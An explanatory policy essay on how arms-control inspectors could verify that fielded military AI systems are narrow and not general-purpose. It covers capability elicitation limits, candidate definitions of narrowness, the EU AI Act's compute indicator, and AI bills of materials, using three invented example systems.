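# Verifying That Fielded Military AI Systems Lack General Capabilities

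## What an inspector would have to confirm

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify vehicles in drone footage, sort reports from many sensors and find weaknesses in computer networks. Some of this software does a single job, while some draws on models that can also write, translate, program and plan. Some proposals for limiting military AI would allow the single-purpose software and ban anything with broader abilities. Such a rule is of little use unless somebody can check compliance, and an inspector would have to examine a system already in service and judge what it cannot do.

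### Models, weights and fielded systems

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by running the model on many examples and adjusting them whenever the output is wrong. The finished weights determine what the model does, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file.

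*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from more than thirty governments and international bodies, describes how models are usually developed. Developers first train a model on a very large and varied body of text, images or sound, which takes a great deal of computing power and gives the model broad competence. They or another organisation may then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images, to improve the model in one field. The model they started from is called the base model. Some developers publish their model's weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights and let other programs send requests to the model through a software interface, often called an API.

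An AI system is one or more models together with everything else that makes them usable. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. In a military system, the other parts include hardware and connections to other machines. Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as AI designed for one task or a few very similar ones, and general-purpose AI as AI that can perform many. Records can show what a system was designed to do, but it may be able to do much more. A limit on general capability, meaning competence across many unrelated tasks, therefore has to apply to what the system can do.

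A fielded system is one in operational use rather than in a laboratory or on a test range. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), lists design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and employment as separate stages. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive doesn't cover laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments. After that, a weapon needs one senior review before formal development and another before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive either for urgent military need. The department also asks for a new review when a modified weapon's algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially from those it approved before. None of these requirements concerns how broad a system's abilities are. Cyber tools follow other policies, as a Pentagon official explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates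 guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

A limit on fielded systems would not cover a general-purpose model in a military laboratory. That gap is tolerable for missiles, because turning a prototype into a fielded weapon takes factories and years, but the last step in fielding a model may be copying a file.

### Three invented systems

The question takes quite different forms in different systems, and three invented ones show how. None of them describes a real product.

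The *recogniser* is a model on a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The model labels the vehicles in pictures from the munition's camera. The munition has 8 gigabytes of on-board memory and no radio after launch, so in flight it has only what its owner loaded beforehand.

The *fusion platform* runs in a data centre. It ranks detections (reports of possible objects of interest) from drones and satellites so that analysts see the most urgent first. The ranking model is modest, but the platform can also call language models through a software interface, for instance to summarise the reports behind a ranking.

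A cyber unit uses the *intrusion tool* to break into an opponent's networks. It made the tool by fine-tuning an open-weight general-purpose model. The unit would describe the tool as software for one purpose, and that may be true of how the unit uses it.

### Verification and Nitze's standard

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging information to decide whether a party keeps its obligations. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, takes his definition from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and warns that computer scientists use the word to mean analysing whether software behaves as expected. An arms inspector makes a judgement based on evidence and is not expected to produce a formal proof.

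On how good the judgement must be, Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, from a 1996 Senate committee report on the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the other side exceeds the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, Nitze said, the United States should be able to "detect such violation in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit of the violation. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the agency's deputy director gave senators nearly the same test for the INF Treaty, the US–Soviet ban on missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and added that the ability to detect and respond also deters violations.

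Nitze's standard spares the inspector some work because it covers only militarily significant violations. If the recogniser turns out to read road signs as well as label vehicles, it has breached its declared task list, but the breach probably changes nothing on a battlefield. The requirement to detect violations in time to respond is harder to meet, because a state may be able to break a narrowness limit just by installing software, whereas breaking a missile limit means building something that other states may see. Where the full standard is out of reach, Mittelsteadt allows for the weaker aim of making states unsure that they can cheat undetected, which may lead them to cheat less.

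His problem was also simpler than this one. He asked whether a machine such as a drone contains AI at all and, if so, which functions the AI can command. Under a narrowness limit, both sides accept that the AI is there and disagree about how broad its capabilities are. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification relied on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings that distinguished one missile from another, and that AI has nothing comparable. An instrument held against the munition's casing cannot detect whether the recogniser can also write code.

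### Why presence is easier to show than absence

If an inspector connects a keyboard to the recogniser and it translates a paragraph of French, that one test shows the system can do more than label vehicles. A nonsense reply would show only that this request failed in this form, and the system might still respond to a different request or to the same one put differently.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, state that a success shows a capability is present and so sets a lower bound on what the model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers got the best out of the model. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, which measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the test's buffer overflows, which are flaws that let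 an attacker write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Project Naptime then built better tools around the same model, with the same weights, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

If a model succeeds at some kind of task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it will fail *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That probability drops below 5% once *p* is larger than roughly 3/*n*, so after 300 straight failures an inspector can conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is under about 1%. But this limit applies only to one way of asking, on one kind of task. A new tool or a little more training gives the model a new success rate, and the 300 failures may provide no evidence about it. More failures of the same sort would lower the limit on the original *p* without resolving that uncertainty.

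According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), people who test AI now widely accept that a claim that a model cannot do something is only as good as the effort spent trying to get the model to do it. How much effort is enough depends on the opponent. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could in principle assess the danger of misuse if they were better than any attacker at drawing out what the model can do, but they doubt testers can match a nation-state. An inspector of military systems has to outdo a nation-state, usually one that holds the weights, employs the engineers and can take as long as it likes.

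An inspector can sometimes show that a system lacks a capability without relying on failed attempts to elicit it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* treats an agent as a way of sorting inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart, and observes that the agent must respond identically to any two inputs in the same group. If the recogniser's camera records no colour, no set of weights will let it distinguish a green lorry from a grey one of equal brightness. This is a true upper bound, but only on one distinction, and a colour-blind model might still be able to program. To rule out general capability, an inspector needs a limit that applies to many tasks at once, which is much harder to establish.

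### Three ways a narrow-looking system can be general

General capabilities may already be in the weights. This is the obvious concern with the intrusion tool, whose base model was trained on a broad range of material before the cyber unit received it. Fine-tuning for intrusion does not require removing what the model learned earlier. The tool may offer users a menu of six commands and refuse everything else, but the underlying model could still draft a speech or plan a supply route if someone bypassed the menu. The recogniser could contain similar hidden capabilities, within the limits of its memory. In both cases the evidence is on the device, but the inspector needs permission to examine it and the skill to do so.

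An update can add the ability after an inspection. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers routinely keep fine-tuning their models after release and connect them to new sources of information, and how abilities build up over successive rounds. An update can also change only the software around the weights, as Project Naptime did. Mittelsteadt concludes that an inspection gives certainty "only in the very short term", since the owner could alter the code as soon as the inspector leaves. A Pentagon strategy memo of January 2026 requires the newest commercial models to reach the department's networks within 30 days of release, according to ZDNet Korea's *Speed over Perfection* (2026, in Korean). Under that rule, a model released the day after an inspection could be in use a month later.

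A system can gain general capabilities through a link to another model. An inspector could test the fusion platform's ranking model for a year and correctly conclude that it can only rank, but still be wrong about the system, because the platform can send a request to a language model and use the answer. Language models are already available on military networks. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article about the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, reported that GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI portal, had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, with technology from OpenAI, Google and others. By the end of August, the portal had models from three competing companies, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The portal is for staff, and its existence doesn't show that targeting software calls these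 models, but it does mean that a general-purpose model may be on the same network as the system under inspection. Defence contractors have also partnered with AI companies to build military tools on frontier models, and Fujimoto and Benz expect those models to end up augmenting existing ones.

The recogniser has no radio, so it is safe from this last route in flight, but it could be updated at any time before launch. The fusion platform is open to all three routes.

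### Who is inspecting

What anyone can confirm depends on what the owner will let them see, and four kinds of inspector can expect very different treatment.

The owning state has the most access and the clearest reasons to use it. It can open its own hardware, read its own network logs and order its engineers to answer questions, but it may know less about a model it bought. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that guidance the US Department of Defense (now rebranded the Department of War) issued in October 2026 lets buyers require model or system documentation from contractors and, depending on use and risk, ask about training, evaluations and safeguards. The guidance is meant to police political bias, so the documents may not help much in judging how broad a model's abilities are. What a contractor can supply will also vary with its place in the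 supply chain and its relationship with the model's developer, according to the guidance as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). An owner can need this information for reasons unrelated to any treaty. The Pentagon, for example, had to know where Anthropic's Claude models were to remove them.

An ally sees the system through the connection between the two armed forces. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across all its services has a version that includes key allies and partners. A partner in such a network would learn what messages the fusion platform sends and receives. It could reasonably ask for test results, but it would probably not get the weights and might hesitate to press a larger partner for them.

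A treaty partner is assumed to be a rival and gets only the access the treaty's text grants. The INF Treaty was the first in US history to put American inspectors on Soviet soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). Its inspections ended in May 2001, though the ban lasted until 2019 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020). For AI, the parties would first have to agree on what to share, whether weights, code, training data or logs, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Mittelsteadt thinks full access to a military system's software is politically unlikely. Without it, an inspector cannot rule out that the forbidden program is hidden in a part that was not examined.

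A neutral body, staffed by people from states outside the dispute or by an international agency, might be given more access than a rival because it has no weapons programme that could use what it learns. It could examine sensitive material and report only whether the system complies. Both sides would have to trust its staff not to leak. It would also need specialists who can draw out a model's capabilities as fully as the owner's engineers can, and AI companies and armed forces want to hire the same people.

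The intrusion tool is hard to inspect under any of these arrangements. Much of its value depends on the opponent not knowing which flaws it exploits, and an inspector who tests it properly may learn what those flaws are.

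## Defining "narrow" so that it can be checked

Before the First World War, European states outlawed poison gas only when it was released from projectiles. In its first large-scale chlorine attack, at the Second Battle of Ypres, Germany released the gas from canisters, which *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre) describes as technically allowable. An inspector who checked every German shell before the battle could truthfully have reported full compliance.

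A narrowness limit could fail in the same way, because "field only narrow AI" can mean at least four things. A *function list* would limit a fielded system to the tasks its owner has declared. A *breadth ceiling* would cap the number of unrelated tasks the system can do well. An *origin rule* would ban any system derived from a general-purpose model, and a *connection rule* would ban any system that can send requests to one. An inspector would need different evidence for each, and the three invented systems get different verdicts.

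| Rule | What the inspector examines | Recogniser | Fusion platform | Intrusion tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function list | Declared tasks, manuals, mission logs | Passes | Passes if the list includes summarising | Passes if the list limits use; fails if it limits ability |
| Breadth ceiling | Scores on an agreed set of tests | Probably passes | Ranking model passes; whole platform fails | Probably fails |
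| Origin rule | Training records, contracts, weights | Depends how its maker built it | Ranking model may pass; the models it calls fail | Fails |
| Connection rule | Radios, network settings, traffic logs | Passes in flight | Fails | Passes if it runs on the unit's own computers |

### What a system does and what it can do

The function list resembles how armed forces already describe equipment. An inspector would compare the declared tasks with manuals and logs, and might watch an operator at work. This would establish what people use the system for. The intrusion tool would pass such a check until somebody bypassed its menu. If the treaty limits what the system *can* do, the inspector has to show that it cannot perform any task off the list, and the manuals are little help with that.

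There is good precedent for regulating purpose. Protocol IV of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibits lasers "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions" to blind people permanently, but sets no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre say this wording spared states from having to predict how lasers would develop, and they judge the ban successful so far. The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines what it bans partly by purpose.

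Purpose is a poor test of whether a model is narrow, because a general-purpose model can perform tasks that nobody designed it for. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, a law on AI sold or used in the EU, defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, according to the text published by the European Commission. Under a treaty, the inspected party would write those documents, so it would be stating the purpose of its own system.

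Lamberth and Scharre propose prohibiting particular military applications of AI, provided that states can word the ban clearly and verify it. They don't try to separate narrow from general AI. Their example is the ban on bullets designed to explode inside the body, which did not cover other exploding projectiles. Such a ban might forbid software to attack people without a human decision, and it would apply equally to the recogniser and to a general-purpose model. An inspector would look at the step between detection and attack and wouldn't need to assess how general the model is. But a state could still field general-purpose models in every application the treaty didn't name.

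### Putting a number on breadth

To enforce a breadth ceiling, the parties need a way to count. Suppose they agree on 50 unrelated kinds of task, from identifying vehicles to translating French, and scale the scores so that 0 is guesswork and 1 is the level of a trained person. Call a system competent at a task if it scores at least 0.5. If *aᵢ* is the score on task *i*, then

*B* = the number of tasks for which *aᵢ* ≥ 0.5,

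and the treaty might require *B* ≤ 3. A recogniser that scores 0.95 on two vehicle tasks and 0 on everything else has *B* = 2 and passes. The intrusion tool, with a general-purpose model underneath, might be competent at twenty.

The parties would have to negotiate the 50 tasks, the 0.5 and the 3, because the meaning of "narrow" does not determine any of them. Each side would want a standard that its own systems meet. The treaty would also have to specify what is being tested, since the fusion platform's ranking model could pass alone while the platform, with its language models attached, fails. A score below the ceiling would not prove that a system is narrow, because a system can fail a test of a capability it has.

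### Ancestry and connections

An origin rule judges a system by how it was made rather than by what it can do. The inspector looks for training records and supplier contracts, and may compare the system's weights with those of published models. If the recogniser's maker started from random weights and trained only on labelled pictures of vehicles, nobody needs to spend weeks trying to make it translate French, because its training data contained none. If the records are genuine, they are far better evidence that the system lacks a capability than a run of failed tests.

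The rule would also ban some narrow systems. The maker might have started from an open-weight general-purpose model because that needed fewer labelled pictures, then cut it down until it could only label vehicles. The recogniser would break the rule even if no wider ability survived.

Under a connection rule, the inspector examines the system's current radios, network permissions and records of outgoing requests. The fusion platform fails this inspection, but the intrusion tool passes if it runs on the unit's own computers, because it already contains its general-purpose model. A serious limit needs both a connection rule and an origin rule. A connection rule alone would encourage states to copy general-purpose models onto their machines, and an origin rule alone would let a ranking model that satisfies it call any other model.

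The definition also needs to specify whether a person who moves data between systems counts as a connection. An analyst could paste a report from the fusion platform into the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal and paste the summary back. Prohibiting this would extend the treaty to routine office work, but allowing it would let operators do by hand what the software is forbidden to do.

### The European Union's definition

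The EU's AI Act is an example of such a line written into law. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It defines a general-purpose AI *system* as one that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. The wording here predates the Act's amendment in July 2026 by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

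None of this binds an armed force. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who supplies or uses them. The reasons in the EU AI Act's *Recital 24* include that the EU's founding treaty makes member states responsible for national security and that their defence policies are subject to public international law. The exclusion covers systems, so a company that also sells the underlying model commercially in the EU would seem to keep its duties for the model. The Act is useful here as an example of drafting that an arms-control negotiator could borrow or avoid.

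The definition does not specify how much generality is significant or how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission tried to fill this gap in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding. It thought it infeasible to list the capabilities a general-purpose model must have and wanted conditions that were "simple to check", so it chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Under its indicator, a model is general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission singled out language because no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

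For large language models of the usual design, the guidelines give an approximation:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is training compute, *P* is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training run. Someone who holds the weights can count *P*, but *D* is a fact about the past, and an inspector has to get it from the developer's records. The indicator is simple to check for a company that trained its own model and wants to obey the law. For an inspector facing a reluctant state, it is another claim to verify.

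The Commission's own examples show that the results can be odd. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to about 7.5 × 10²² operations and falls below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and at 1.3 × 10²³ operations it falls above. The Act's recitals presume generality in models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data, which suggests the opposite result for both. The Commission also accepts estimates within 30%, so the true figure for the smaller model could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.7 × 10²³, on either side of the threshold.

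A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If language models improved at that rate, the compute needed for a given ability would halve four times in three years, falling from 10²³ operations to about 6 × 10²¹.

The Commission treats the threshold as a presumption that the facts can overturn in either direction. In its example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can do competently, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it performs a wide range of tasks well. Settling a disputed case therefore means testing the model, which raises the same difficulties as the breadth ceiling.

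The recogniser does not meet the indicator, because it picks labels from a fixed set and generates no language. The intrusion tool meets it if the base model took more than 10²³ operations to train, since the Commission counts computer code as text. The fusion platform's ranking model probably does not meet it, but the language models the platform calls do. Whether the platform itself is a general-purpose system depends on how much its users can get it to do.

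The guidelines also give a company that modifies someone else's model the duties of a general-purpose model's provider if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the intrusion tool's base model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 24 trillion tokens, which takes about 10²⁴ operations. Because *P* stays the same, the cyber unit would have to train on about 8 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens falls short by a factor of 80,000. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present. The one-third rule determines which company has the provider's duties. A treaty should not use it to decide when a system no longer counts as a version of its base model, because a model can go through a great deal of further training and still be general.

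### Hard cases

Some systems are hard to classify under any wording. A small language model might score 0.3 on each of the 50 tasks above, and it could fit in the recogniser's 8 gigabytes, so the case could arise in practice. Its *B* is 0, which makes it narrower than the recogniser by that measure. If the treaty instead capped the *average* score at 0.1, the small model would fail at 0.3 and the recogniser would pass at 0.038. I expect most people would prefer the average here, since a weak generalist may become a strong one with better tools or a little fine-tuning. But a cap on the average can also exclude a narrow system because it is excellent at several related jobs.

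A general-purpose model may also have helped to make a narrow system. Suppose one labelled a million pictures for the recogniser's maker, choosing one of 16 vehicle types each time. Each choice carries at most 4 bits of information, so the labels can pass on at most 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, about vehicle types in particular pictures. The ability to program seems unlikely to pass through such labels. Much more could get through if the model had written long explanations for the recogniser to imitate. An origin rule could therefore allow labels from a short fixed list and forbid inherited weights and free text, and an inspector could check the labels by opening the training set.

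The Commission has already had to decide which supporting compute counts toward a model's total. For the most advanced class of models, a developer who generates private synthetic data must include the compute spent generating it, even for samples it discards. The developer need not include the compute spent training the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. That exclusion may be reasonable when measuring the effort behind one model, but it would be a large loophole in an arms-control treaty, since distillation can give a small model some of a large one's abilities.

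Code is easier to deal with, because even if a general-purpose model wrote the recogniser's image-loading software, the result is ordinary software that an inspector can read. An origin rule that covered code would ban almost any system whose programmers had used an AI assistant, and would not show what the system can do.

The last case is a set of narrow models joined by a planner, a program that decides which model to call and in what order. If the planner is a language model, it is the general-purpose component and the origin rule applies to it. If the planner follows fixed rules written by engineers, each part may pass every test, but ten models in chains of up to five calls can combine in 111,110 ways (10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵), too many for an inspector to try. A ceiling that only counts tasks might reject this system for having ten good tools. General capability also includes tasks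 the system was not built for, so the inspector should test the whole assembly on such a task. A fixed planner with no suitable tool will fail, and the inspector can find the reason in the code.

### False alarms and misses

Each of these rules will misclassify some systems, but the drafters can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A false alarm treats a narrow system as general, and a miss treats a general system as narrow. Suppose a state fields 1,000 AI systems, 40 of them general. A strict rule that misses 5% of the general systems and wrongly flags 20% of the narrow ones would produce 2 misses and 192 false alarms. A looser rule that misses 40% and wrongly flags 2% would produce 16 misses and about 19 false alarms.

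The Commission favoured fewer false alarms. Its early reference list included several models trained with less than 10²³ operations, but it dropped them because academic groups and non-profits had made them for research, and it changed the threshold it had first proposed. That suits a market regulator, whose false alarms create needless paperwork for small developers. But a military laboratory might adapt a small research model, so an arms-control threshold would probably have to be lower. False alarms also do more harm between rivals, because the accused state must either withdraw a weapon it was entitled to keep or open it to the other side to clear its name.

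One way to soften this is to borrow from the Act's procedure for the most advanced models, which presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". A provider may contest the classification, but it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for exemption. A treaty could likewise presume that any system derived from a general-purpose model is general and let the owner prove otherwise. The intrusion tool's six-command menu would then not exempt it. Proving that general capabilities are absent would be as hard for the owner as for anyone else, but the owner has the weights and the records and can choose what to reveal.

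Evidence from earlier arms control gives reasons both for and against a blunt origin rule. Lamberth and Scharre find that in wartime states have kept to complete bans better than to rules with permitted exceptions, which favours an origin rule over a negotiated score. They also warn against limits that a state can break by accident. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities until German bombers strayed off target and hit central London in August 1940. A breadth ceiling is easy to break by accident because an update can unintentionally widen a system's abilities. But Lamberth and Scharre also conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. An origin rule strict enough to miss very little would cover every system that began as a general-purpose model, and states that rely on building systems this way may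 refuse to sign.

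## Declaring the models inside a system

Whichever limit the parties choose, an inspector needs to know what is in a system before deciding what to test. The owner already has most of that information, so the natural first step is for the owner to write it down. Software companies use a software bill of materials, a formal list of a program's components and where they came from. If extended to cover models and training data, it could serve as the inspected party's initial declaration.

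The inspector would know from the list which models to ask for, and the owner would be committed to claims that later evidence could contradict. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that a difference between a supplier's list and its product can be a breach of contract in itself. A treaty could likewise make an undeclared language model in the fusion platform a violation, so nobody would need to measure how many tasks the model can do.

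### What a software list records

The current reference for software lists is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in July with agencies from thirteen other countries as voluntary guidance. Under this guidance, a list gives each component's name, version, producer, licence, database identifiers, the components it depends on, and a hash, which is a short string that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. The list also gives its author's name and signature, a timestamp, and the stage at which the author made it. An inspector would prefer a list made from the finished program to one made from source code, because the armed force runs the finished program.

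CISA wants readers to be able to conclude that a flaw in a component doesn't affect them if the component isn't on the list. An inspector would similarly like to conclude that a system contains no general-purpose model if none is listed. But the cyber unit could truthfully fill in three of the standard fields for the intrusion tool without mentioning its base model.

The first is the producer. CISA asks for the one organisation that created the component, and the cyber unit did create the fine-tuned model. The second is the dependency field. CISA counts one component as a dependency of another if the other needs it to operate. Fine-tuning usually produces a complete new set of weights, so the tool runs without the original model. If the unit had instead kept the base model unchanged and stored its fine-tuning in a small add-on file called an adapter, the base model would be a dependency and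 would belong on the list. The third is the hash, which won't match the base model's because fine-tuning changed the weights.

The unit might even leave the model off the list. CISA allows a list to exclude files that are not code, and model weights are numbers rather than code. Leaving the model off might comply with the wording of the guidance, but it would defeat the purpose, because CISA counts AI systems as components and accepts that they may need extra fields.

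### The G7's fields for AI

Extra fields for AI already existed by then. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, including CISA, published about fifty minimum elements for AI systems. The elements are in seven groups, which cover the list itself, the system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

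Several of these would help an inspector. The producer field can list more than one organisation, including whoever did the original training. The model description covers capabilities, known limitations and *lineage*, meaning the earlier model the producer fine-tuned or distilled. Other elements record the number of parameters, the architecture and the stages of training. The dataset entries cover where the data came from and, for synthetic data, how it was made, so the recogniser's maker could disclose there that a general-purpose model labelled its pictures. An element on data flow lists the interfaces of outside services, and the fusion platform's owner would declare there the language models the platform calls.

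No element measures how broad a model's abilities are. The working group considered adding an element for autonomy but decided against it, partly because countries may address autonomy through safety rules. The owner writes the entry for the intended application area, so it has the same weakness as the AI Act's "intended purpose".

Friedman and Leiserson doubt that the G7 document can serve as a minimum, because it describes its elements as not mandatory. They also think some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for suppliers to fill in consistently. Their own proposal has fewer fields and separates facts that the G7 combines. The model's *supplier* is whoever the user got it from, its *origin* is the organisation that first trained or published it, and its *lineage* is the model or models it derives from. They concede that lineage is hard to state precisely after heavy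 retraining or when a developer has merged several models.

Lineage is also one of the fields suppliers are least willing to fill in. Many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, so Friedman and Leiserson expect the information to be missing most often for the most widely used models. They would keep the field anyway and have suppliers mark the gap as a known unknown. CISA's rule is stricter because it requires the author to state whether missing information is unknown or withheld.

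That distinction would be useful in a treaty. An owner that withholds a model's lineage admits to knowing it, so it would be fair to presume that the model is general. An answer of "unknown" is harder to deal with. An armed force that bought its recogniser from a contractor may not know where the contractor's model came from, but one that does know could give the same answer.

### Recording a base model in CycloneDX and SPDX

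Suppliers write these lists in machine-readable formats, and CISA names two widely used ones, CycloneDX and SPDX. Both can record a base model, but in different places.

In CycloneDX, a model is a component of the type "machine-learning-model". Its record can include a pedigree section that lists the model's ancestors, including its base model. Since version 3, SPDX has used separate entries for the model and its base model, with a third entry that links them and marks one as a descendant of the other. Another kind of link connects a model to its training data. An inspector would therefore look inside the model's own record in a CycloneDX file and search the links in an SPDX file.

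Neither SPDX nor CycloneDX requires authors to state a model's ancestry, and a file without it is still valid. In SPDX, an author can link the model to "none" to claim that it has no ancestor, or to "no assertion" to make no claim. CycloneDX lets authors mark a system's list of parts as complete, incomplete or unknown, but this doesn't show whether a model has an ancestor.

Authors may also record a model's ancestors in other fields. *Minimum Elements*, a tool developer's first attempt to match AI elements to CycloneDX, posted on GitHub, put the details of a model's creation in its model card, a general description of the model, or in a catch-all section called "properties". An inspector's program that checked only the pedigree would miss an ancestor recorded in either place. Friedman and Leiserson want any agreed set of fields to map cleanly onto both formats. A treaty could go further and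 specify the exact entry, with "none" as the only acceptable way to declare that a model has no ancestor.

### A declaration for the intrusion tool

An honest declaration for the intrusion tool, cut down to the lines that matter here, might look like this. The names are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Intrusion tool, version 3.2 |
| Intended application | Testing and entering computer networks |
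| Model producer | Cyber unit |
| Model properties | Transformer, 7 billion parameters |
| Training | Fine-tuning, two stages |
| Datasets | Records of past intrusions, 100 million tokens |
| Lineage | Fine-tuned from Larch-7B, an open-weight language model |
| Outside services | None |

The lineage line shows that the model was derived from a general-purpose one, which is enough to decide the case under a rule based on origin. Every other line is consistent with a tool built for one purpose.

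If the unit deleted that line, the rest of the declaration would look odd, because a model with 7 billion parameters cannot learn to write working code from 100 million tokens. The base model in this example trained on 24 trillion, 240,000 times as many. The term "fine-tuning" also implies an earlier model. To make the omission believable, the unit would have to change the training line and invent a very large dataset with a plausible origin, which an inspector could ask to see.

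A declaration is much better evidence that a system is general than that it is narrow. A cyber unit has little reason to say that its tool was built from a general-purpose model if it wasn't, so an inspector can mostly accept that declaration. If the unit declares that no such model was used, the inspector has to check, for instance by comparing the tool's weights with those of published models.

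### The US Army's attempt

The US Army tried to get declarations of this kind from its own suppliers. In August 2023, Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, asked companies at a conference in Georgia to comment on an "AI bill of materials" that would disclose where their algorithms came from. Colin Demarest of the defence news site C4ISRNET quoted Bang assuring them that the Army didn't want their intellectual property and would not reverse-engineer their products to put them out of business.

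The Army also asked for ideas on producing the lists automatically for Project Linchpin, its programme for supplying AI to intelligence, cyber and electronic warfare systems. According to Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, the proposed list consisted of the software used to build and validate the model, a description of the model and its training data, and the lineage of that data.

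The security company Trail of Bits supported the idea in its full reply but criticised the design. Brown, Travers and Khlaaf, in *Trail of Bits's Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI*, pointed out that the proposed list "doesn't cover third party prediction APIs", meaning models that another company runs. The recogniser could have had a full entry, but the fusion platform's list would have described its ranking model and left out the language models it calls. Brown and colleagues also noted that the list omitted specialised hardware, and that somebody who controls part of a running system can load new weights that no list written beforehand would include.

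They expected writing the lists by hand to cost too much for all but trivial systems, partly because outside model developers and data vendors have much of the knowledge needed. They estimated that automatic tools would cost $2 million to $4 million to develop. That is small by defence standards, so the price of the tools alone doesn't explain what the Army did next.

Demarest's *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler 'baseball cards'* reports that by April 2024, after meetings with defence contractors, the Army was turning to an "AI summary card". Bang compared it to a baseball card, with some statistics about the algorithm and its intended use, and described it as less detailed and less threatening to industry's intellectual property. At the same briefing, Bharat Patel, an Army project lead, still wanted to know how the original model was trained and who had touched it. A card for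 the intrusion tool could accurately describe its algorithm and intended use without including either piece of information.

Lists of ordinary software fared better. The U.S. Army's *Software Bill of Materials Policy*, signed in August 2024, directs programme managers to require these lists in new contracts, and it covers commercial, open-source and contractor-developed software. For off-the-shelf products, the vendor has to deliver a list only where one is commercially available. The policy doesn't mention AI models, and it excludes cloud services "at this time", so it wouldn't cover a language model that the fusion platform reached as a cloud service.

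The Army settled for less than it had asked for, even though it had large contracts to award. A treaty partner would be asking for more sensitive information with less leverage. Disclosure seems to be a bigger obstacle than record-keeping, since Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep internal AI lists already.

### A ban that depends on ancestry

The US Congress banned certain foreign AI from military systems in the defence act for fiscal 2026, so contractors must know where their models came from to comply. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, as reproduced in AGORA, orders the removal of "covered" AI from the Department of Defense's systems and forbids contractors to use it in their work for the department. The term covers any AI, "or successor" AI, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer,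 or firms that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least a 20% stake in.

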